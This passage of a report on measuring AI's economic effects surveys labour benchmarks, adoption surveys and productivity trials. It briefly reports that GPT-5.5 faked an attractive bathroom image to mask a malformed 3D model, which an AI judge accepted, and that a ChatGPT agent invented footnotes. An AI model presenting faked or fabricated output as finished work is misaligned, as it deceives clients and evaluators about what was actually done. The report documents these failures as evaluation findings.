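The models must have improved too. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all worked under the new conditions, yet Fable 5 succeeded on about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two, because its developer charges more for it, but the Center for AI Safety set these limits so that agents would seldom reach them.

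The budgets also show that substitution can be feasible without being profitable. A run that used the full $150 would cost less than a typical $200 project but more than many of the cheaper ones. Mazeika and colleagues therefore report a separate measure called "autoflation", which is how much the total cost of the 240 projects falls if clients use AI wherever its work is acceptable and cheaper.

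Human judges make the index slow and expensive to run, so the Center tried to replace them with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older AI models and then applied it to newer ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges had accepted 6.25 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of work AI agents do worst. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help track relative progress.

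### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of occupations. OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each, 1,320 in total, which take an expert seven hours on average. For instance, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment, and an investigator has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better or declare a tie.

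Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* notes that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the benchmark launched in 2025, scored 47 percent. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. Ties count as successes, so a system as good as the professionals would score 57 percent if 14 percent of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore better than the professionals on these tasks, though graders still preferred the person's work about a quarter of the time.

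More recent results are harder to interpret. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, reports a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on an internal second version of the test, which uses longer workflows from real projects. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 earned a rating of 1861 on a separate version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Such ratings are based on comparisons between models, so they cannot show how any model compares with a professional.

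Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each takes an expert about two hours. One task is to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The agent has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also contains papers on an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws. An AI grader checks the answer against a list of facts it should contain. Checking for listed facts is easier than judging a 3D model, so the AI judge's failure on RLI projects does not discredit these scores.

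The best score on APEX-Agents was 30 percent in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent and Opus 5.5 at 73.5. Mercor has revised the tasks since then, so some of the increase may not reflect progress. The tasks are also public, which makes it easier for developers to train on them.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law |
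| Origin | Mostly past paid work | Professionals wrote them | Professionals wrote them |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Office documents | Text |
| Material supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Graders | People, who compare with a professional's work | People, who compare with a professional's work | AI, with a list of required facts |
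| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Best score, autumn 2026 | 21% | No comparable score | 75.5% |

People miss some of the facts on a list of required facts too, so a score of 75 percent does not mean that AI does three-quarters as well as a person. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton 2026), Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. They scored about 37 percent on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts, and each took ten minutes or less. The same model scores 54.5 percent on the full accounting benchmark, whose tasks are longer and less tidy. Without a human score for the full tasks, it is hard to tell whether an accountant would do better or worse.

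### Broad gains or sudden jumps

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a large MIT study, combines the O*NET approach with actual trials. AI models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, and people with experience of the work provided over 60,000 evaluations. The aim was to find out whether AI advances like a crashing wave, with abrupt jumps on a few tasks at a time, or like a rising tide, with steady gains on many tasks at once.

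Mertens and colleagues found that AI improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on small groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers project success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

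One would expect broad gains if developers are improving something general. If progress came from training models on one occupation after another, success would probably jump in each occupation at a different time. But the study includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, and its standard for success is work of minimally sufficient quality. It therefore shows broad progress within text work, but cannot show that this progress extends to the 3D models and videos in the RLI.

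The best score on the RLI more than quintupled between February and October 2026, which looks more like a wave. But steady improvement can produce such a jump when every part of a project has to be right. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. It completes about 3 percent of such projects (0.7¹⁰). If its success rate on each part rises to 85 percent, it completes about 20 percent. This calculation is crude, but it shows how a moderate gain in skill could produce roughly the rise seen on the RLI. It also fits an early finding by Mazeika and colleagues that newer models usually did better when judges compared AI agents with each other, even while nearly all of them failed almost every project.

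### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026 the best AI beat professionals on GDPval and failed 96 percent of RLI projects. Both results can be right, because the tests differ in task length, file types, the information supplied and the standard for accepting work.

Length alone probably explains little of the gap, although RLI projects take about four times as long on average and Brand and Burnham consider length part of the reason. When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken the professional, the AI's success rate did not fall as the hours increased. The models could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

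The kinds of file seem to matter most. GDPval mostly requires research and writing, and the results are usually office documents. An RLI project may require an agent to operate 3D or video software and see what is wrong with the result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites an estimate that the tasks AI could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter when it had to operate a computer by sight. Some standard programs, such as Photoshop, also do not run on the Linux computers the agents used. The early RLI successes in writing and data work also suggest that file type matters, because those projects were the most like GDPval's.

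Windfall Trust emphasises the difference in context, since GDPval's instructions are detailed whereas freelance clients leave much unsaid. Brand and Burnham note that both GDPval and RLI provide all the information the task requires. These accounts are compatible. One RLI project, for example, gives an agent a recorded voiceover and asks for a 60-second animated advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company's brand. The brief includes every necessary file but leaves the characters, colours and pacing to the animator. Irrelevant material does not seem to be a lasting obstacle, since APEX-Agents includes plenty of it and scores there have risen sharply.

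GDPval and RLI also set different standards for acceptance. A GDPval grader can prefer the AI's report because it is clearer overall, even if it has a flaw that would have made the client send it back. An RLI judge has to decide whether a client would accept the work as finished. Fable 5's version of an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless, and the Center concluded that it would not pass. The RLI standard is closer to what substitution requires, because the AI has not replaced a jeweller if the client still has to hire one to fix the prongs.

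The standard would also be hard for people to meet. A score of 100 percent requires matching the original professional on every project, and a second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short on some. No single freelancer could come close across all 23 categories. An automation rate of 21 percent is low for a replacement workforce but might be high for one person.

### From tasks to whole jobs

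Even a perfect score on all three tests would not show that AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham object that the tasks are too self-contained. In each task, the worker gets one set of instructions and makes one delivery, with no chance to ask the client a question or respond to feedback. The worker does not need to know the company's policies or remember last month's decisions. The RLI also leaves out projects that involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work that people do in teams.

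Brand and Burnham nevertheless expect progress on these tests to track how useful AI is. They point to programming, where AI writes much of the code and people spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. If AI scored highly, they would expect other professions to change in similar ways. An architect, for example, might review floor plans instead of drawing them. On this view, the tests measure how useful AI is as an assistant on separate tasks, and are much weaker evidence that it could replace the architect.

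Epoch AI's newsletter argued that GDPval was failing as an early indicator of automation, because models had matched experts on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. This argument is weak by itself, since the effects would also be muted if the test were accurate and firms were slow to adopt AI. Finding out which explanation is right requires trying AI on a complete job, including its untidy parts.

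In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried AI systems on three of his organisation's own tasks. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but many of its numbers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after about forty comments from Ho it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes.

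Epoch AI has since turned this exercise into a regular test, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context themselves, and Epoch judges their work by the standards it applies to staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

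The tasks come from one small research organisation, and other employers may accept lower-quality work. But the results support the criticism that tidy tasks overstate how much of a job AI can do. Ho adds that he would not have lost his job even if AI had succeeded on all three tasks, because he would have moved on to something else. If Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, Epoch would still need someone to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

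### Evidence of generality

Trials on paid work are better evidence of generality than most benchmarks, which usually test a single field. In these trials, one system has to do many kinds of work and combine several skills in each. According to Scale Labs, Fable 5.1 scored 99 percent on a test of long software-engineering tasks but 18 percent on the RLI. Someone who had seen only the first score would have badly overestimated the range of work the model could do.

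Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all remote work would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs, unlike the electronic calculator, which could not do the jobs that the people it replaced moved on to. The argument holds only if developers have not trained the AI specifically for the test, which is why 230 of the 240 projects are private. Even so, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar Upwork projects, which would make it harder to tell whether the model had general skills or was more like the thousand specialised machines in the earlier thought experiment.

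The choice of work also affects what a score can show. GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and the best model at launch scored 12 percent. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because they expect AI revenue to come mainly from a few sectors where the most capable models pay for themselves. Choosing fields by expected revenue is reasonable for an investor but a poor way to measure generality, because it leaves out ordinary work in fields such as government and real estate, which a general system should also be able to do.

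Most paid work remains untested. Mercor collected 29 benchmarks and found that they covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O*NET, or about 5 percent. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, where the benchmarks reach 29 of 36 occupations. They reach only 12 of the 89 occupations in which people diagnose and treat patients, and 9 of 62 in education and libraries.

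## How many people and firms use AI at work

Trials on paid work have covered only a small part of the economy. Surveys of AI use cover nearly all of it, but they record whether people use AI and seldom how well it does the work. An adoption rate is the share of people or firms that report using AI. Researchers differ in whom they count, which technologies they treat as AI and how recent the use must be, and their rates for the US in late 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 percent.

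### Three surveys from late 2025

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compared three surveys. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function, and in December 2025 about 18 percent had. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 working-age adults, 41 percent of workers said in November that they used generative AI for their job. In the same month, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked about 1,000 executives which of seven kinds of AI their firms used. Firms that used at least one employed about 78 percent of the workforce.

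All three figures can be right because a small share of firms employs most workers. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. A hypothetical economy might have nine firms with 30 employees each and one with 730. If the large firm and one small firm use AI, 20 percent of firms have adopted it, and 76 percent of workers (760 of 1,000) work at those firms. If 410 of those 760 workers use AI themselves, 41 percent of all workers do.

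Allen thinks the gaps probably come mainly from differences in whom the surveys sample and count. Firm size alone explains less than the example suggests. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own survey by employment, the rate rises only from 18 to 32 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18 and 78. The other 46 must come from the questions, who answers them and which firms take part. The Atlanta Fed's list included robotics and autonomous vehicles, and the figure for language models alone was 54 percent. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use.

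Employees' answers fall between the two. Human Progress quotes a survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which 47 percent of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools. Surveys of workers' own use also disagree. According to The Washington Times (2026), another Federal Reserve survey, from October 2025, found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, well below the 41 percent in Allen's comparison.

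### Newer figures and changing questions

The Census Bureau's rate of AI use among firms rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share of workers who use generative AI for their job reached 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series from the Real-Time Population Survey.

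Longer trends are harder to measure because the Census Bureau has changed its survey question. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". When it broadened the wording, the reported rate of AI use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording, since few manufacturers can have started using AI within those few weeks.

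The old question had also produced a misleading chart, published by the investment firm Apollo in September 2025, in which adoption by large companies appeared to be falling. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader question, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

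The Bureau changed its wording again that month, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". The question now uses that name, with a note that it used to be called AI. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent and the share answering "yes" fell to 24.2 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes, and the "yes" share rose to 25.0 percent in the next survey.

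The choice of sample can matter even more. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 86 percent of the small-business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme and answered its survey used AI. In the Census data, the rate was between 21 and 24 percent for each size class below 50 employees. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

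### How much people use it

An adoption rate counts a clerk who uses a chatbot to reword one email a week the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3 percent of all work hours. If those users work average hours, AI helps them for about six hours of a 40-hour week.

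Use inside firms is also limited. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of US firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

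| What the figure counts (US) | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that recently used AI | 25.0% | October 2026 |
| Workforce at adopting firms, Census Bureau survey | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workforce at adopting firms, Atlanta Fed survey | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
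| Work hours in which it helped | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |

Businesses can use AI often and still spend little on it. Among small-business owners surveyed by Goldman Sachs who use AI, 63 percent use it daily, but 73 percent rely on free tools or pay less than $100 a month (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026).

A firm where one manager occasionally consults a chatbot counts as one adopter, and so does Anthropic, which uses AI far more heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. However, an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, and output that nobody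 has time to read may be worth little.

Another measure of intensity is the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. But the pattern of higher-paid work using more tokens has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens. Tokens are an even worse guide to changes in capability over time, because a better model may need fewer of them to do the same work.

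### The comparison with the computer and the internet

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached about 53 percent adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The comparison dates personal computers from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022.

The 53 percent covers Americans aged 18 to 64 and includes use outside work. The same chapter puts US adoption at 28.3 percent by Microsoft's measure, so the figure depends on its definition as much as the business rates do. The comparison also favours generative AI. In 1984 somebody had to buy a computer before anyone could use one, but when ChatGPT arrived most people already owned a device that could run it, and it was free to try in a browser.

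AI use can also spread quickly even if the typical user places only a modest value on it. The AI Index cites an experiment in which economists asked American users how much they would accept to give up all generative AI for a month. The median answer was $11.40 by early 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier. The average was $125, because some people valued it far more than most.

### Automation and augmentation in Claude's logs

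AI companies can observe use directly instead of asking people to remember it. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and uses an automated classifier to sort them into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user also hands over the task but returns with corrections, such as a request to make an email more casual. Anthropic counts these two types as automation. The other three, which it counts as augmentation, are working on a task with Claude over several rounds, having Claude check the user's work, and learning about a subject.

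Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February for its March report. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 53 percent of those on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, were classified as augmentation. In November 2025 Anthropic had counted 52 percent as augmentation and 45 percent as automation, while in the report before that, automation was slightly ahead. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more. Anthropic classified 77 percent of their use as automation in September 2025, but that share had fallen sharply by February, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

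The automation share depends heavily on which product people use, so it doesn't measure only how much AI can do alone. The median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation. In Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works more independently, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions involve more delegation than chats even when both run on the same model. If users moved from chat to Claude Code, the automation share would rise without any improvement in the model.

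The logs also exclude people who do not use Claude, and its users are unusual. About 30 percent of the respondents to Anthropic's survey of users work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers. India is Claude's second-largest market but ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). A log cannot show whether the user kept the result, or whether anyone would otherwise have been paid to produce it.

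Logs from different companies differ on which tasks people use AI for. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with their own survey, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. This is partly because classifiers usually label conversations without information about the user's job, so a lawyer who has ChatGPT polish a contract would be placed in the editors' category. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4 percent of workers.

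### What adoption reveals about capability

A free and convenient product can spread widely while replacing little paid work. In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 57 percent of US adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. The most common use was looking for information (35.1 percent), while only 4.5 percent had used AI instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

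Rules can also limit the use of AI without changing what it can do. A US government restriction, for example, cut short Claude Fable 5's test on the Remote Labor Index by limiting who could use the model. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers use AI less than exposure scores predict, and suggest that privacy and compliance rules may be one reason, along with modest technical skills.

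Their survey contains better evidence that adoption depends on more than capability. They asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they used generative AI for. Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but no task had a rate above 70 percent, and for most tasks fewer than half of the people who did them used AI. Workers who do the same task can mostly buy the same AI systems, so differences in capability explain little of why only some of them use AI. Experience seems to matter more, because people who already use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others.

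The number of users is therefore almost useless as a measure of capability. It shows that many people find AI worth trying, but they already did when systems were much weaker. Hours of use and spending are somewhat better measures, since people who keep using a tool and paying for it presumably get something from it. The best of these measures would be the amount of work that customers pay for AI to do with little supervision and then accept. As with the translation agency, this would show only the minimum that AI can do, since rules, prices or habits could be keeping customers from giving it more work.

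Customers' choices between models avoid part of this difficulty, because the same rules and habits usually apply to both models. On Claude.ai, people used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 34 percent of software developers' tasks but 12 percent of tutors' tasks. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude and pay by the token, use of Opus rose with the wage for the task about twice as steeply as on Claude.ai. Customers who pay more for the stronger model evidently think it does difficult work better. Their choices can help rank AI models, but they do not show how close any model is to matching a person.

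## Effects on productivity

Productivity is the ratio of output to the labour and other resources used to produce it. Changes in productivity give a better indication of how much more people get done with AI than surveys of AI use, which don't measure this. Economists measure productivity at several levels, and a large gain at one level can be smaller or absent at the next.

### From a task to total factor productivity

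Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them writing reports. AI that halves the time a report takes saves the accountant only five hours a week. If the accountant fills those hours with the usual mix of work, output per worker rises by 14 percent (40 ÷ 35). If the accountant goes home early instead, output per hour rises by 14 percent but output per worker stays the same. The firm's productivity may rise less than the accountant's. For example, if a colleague needs three extra hours a week to check the reports, the firm saves only two hours.

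Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Economists estimate its growth by subtraction:

growth in TFP = growth in output − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

If output grows by 3 percent, hours by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and labour receives 60 percent of income, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 0.8 percent (3 − 0.6 − 1.6). Labour productivity (output per hour) grows by 2 percent, with 0.8 points coming from TFP and 1.2 from more equipment per worker. RAND also lists a more skilled workforce as a source of labour productivity growth.

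Labour productivity can rise because firms buy more computers. This effect seems small for most firms that use AI. Economists at the US central bank surveyed firms and found that extra capital accounted for only about 15 percent of the short-run gains in labour productivity that the firms attributed to AI. According to Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, the economists' explanation is that a typical firm subscribes to AI rather than buying the hardware.

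### The first experiments

Early studies of generative AI found large productivity gains on individual tasks. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and the quality of their work was 18 percent higher. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant, and estimated that it raised productivity by about 15 percent. Stanford HAI puts the gain for less experienced agents at 30 to 35 percent.

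*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which people finished a programming task almost 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot. The task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably common in the AI's training data.

Later experiments took place inside companies. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large firm. Each trial gave a randomly chosen group of developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. These studies are now mostly of historical interest because the tools were far weaker than today's.

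### METR's trials with expert programmers

The research organisation METR tested AI on work that 16 expert developers had already planned to do on open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers, who had worked on them for five years on average, listed 246 bug fixes and other tasks, which took about two hours each.

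For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. Developers who could use it mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to work without AI. They had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to write longer code or divide the work into more pieces could not inflate the result, as it can in studies that count lines of code or completed tasks.

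Becker and colleagues found that developers' average task time was 19 percent longer when AI was allowed than when it was not, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

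The sample was only sixteen developers, though each of them worked both with and without AI. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their own code and the unreliability of the code the AI wrote.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) considers these results only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.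 Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

The bias from such choices can be large. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts the time for five of them by 80 percent and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 40 percent. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 5.4 hours with AI and seven without it, so the saving measured in the trial would be only 23 percent.

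METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6 percent. The speed-up was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25 percent for the developer whom AI helped most. But no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted, and this problem will get worse as AI improves because more people will refuse to work without it.

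Surveys can ask people how much AI helps them without needing a comparison group that works without AI, but the answers are unreliable. METR surveyed about 350 technical workers in 2026 and looked more closely at seven who said AI had raised the value of their work at least tenfold. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that the claims appeared substantially exaggerated in the two cases where METR could examine public work.

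Real gains for individual programmers can create extra work for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes data from the software of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output had risen, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The amount of code is thus a poor measure of a firm's productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from an eightfold rise in the code merged at Anthropic that researchers' output more than doubled. Even that estimate assumes the code is as good as before.

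### Experiments in other occupations

Some of the largest recent trials took place in online retail. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments with millions of users and products on an international shopping platform. AI increased sales in most of the workflows they tested. The effects ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3 percent increase, depending on how much AI added to what the company already did. Sales figures don't depend on anyone's impression of the AI, but some of the extra sales may have come at the expense of other shops, which would make the gain to the whole economy smaller.

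Stanford HAI also lists a study in which marketing teams that created advertisements with AI produced 50 percent more per worker, and one in which accountants using AI increased their weekly client support by 55 percent. Novices had benefited most in customer support, but among the accountants it was experienced workers, who used the AI's confidence scores to decide which results to check.

Skill in using AI seems to matter separately from education. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. People performed better on average with the model, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain. Those who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the model and checking them, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse than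 they would have without AI. Giving participants a map of the subject's concepts made the results more even.

Studies of firms and workplaces find smaller effects than most of the experiments. One study of 12,000 European firms estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, though its data start in 2019, well before ChatGPT was released. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives reported minimal gains so far and expected a 1.4 percent gain over the next three years. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces, in occupations where AI should be especially useful. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports that they found modest productivity gains from chatbots and almost no reduction in working hours.

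### How task savings become a national figure

For small changes, economists can estimate the effect on the whole economy with one multiplication:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated from the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs* that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by value. He assumed, based on work by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, that firms would find AI profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. The early trials suggested that AI would save about 27 percent of labour costs on a task, which is 14.4 percent of total costs because labour accounts for only a little over half of them. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain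 of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

Other forecasters used much higher inputs. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* compares Acemoglu's forecast for the effect on GDP, about 0.1 percent a year, with one of about 1.5 percent from Goldman Sachs. (Acemoglu's GDP figure is higher than his TFP figure because it includes extra investment.)

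Better data now exist for part of the calculation. According to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026), economists need to know how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how much it helps with each task. The share of work hours in which AI helps, which combines the first two, was 6.3 percent in the US in the second quarter of 2026. Labour's share of output was 53.0 percent in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

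The saving on each task is still the least reliable input. The table shows results for TFD's 6 percent, Acemoglu's 27 percent, and the 40 percent that Noy and Zhang found. It uses hours as a proxy for tasks and excludes the cost of AI.

| Inputs | Share of tasks | Labour saving on them | Total cost saving on them | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's ten-year forecast | 4.6% | 27% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
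| Use in mid-2026, small saving | 6.3% | 6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Use in mid-2026, Acemoglu's saving | 6.3% | 27% | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| About four times that use, large saving | 25% | 40% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The last row is hypothetical. If the economy took ten years to get there, TFP would grow about half a percentage point faster each year, roughly eight times Acemoglu's forecast. The middle rows describe existing use. With Acemoglu's own saving per task, AI would already have produced more than the gain he expected over a decade. That comparison is a little unfair to him, because his 4.6 percent covers only work that firms could profitably give to AI, whereas the 6.3 percent includes hours in which AI helped only slightly.

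Published estimates of the effect so far vary even more. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reported in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, puts AI's total contribution to productivity growth at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. Stanford HAI cites one estimate of 1.1 to 1.3 percent for labour productivity, based on the time workers said they had saved, and another of 0.01 percentage points for TFP. METR's developers judged their own time savings badly, so the estimate based on workers' reports deserves the least trust.

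The formula also works only for small changes, because bottleneck tasks limit the gain from large ones. It counts only savings on work that people already do, which leaves out effects that may matter more in the long run. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI may also make research itself more efficient, as the microscope did. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would save employers hardly any money, so it would be worth almost nothing by this formula, although few people could come close to producing one.

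### US productivity in late 2026

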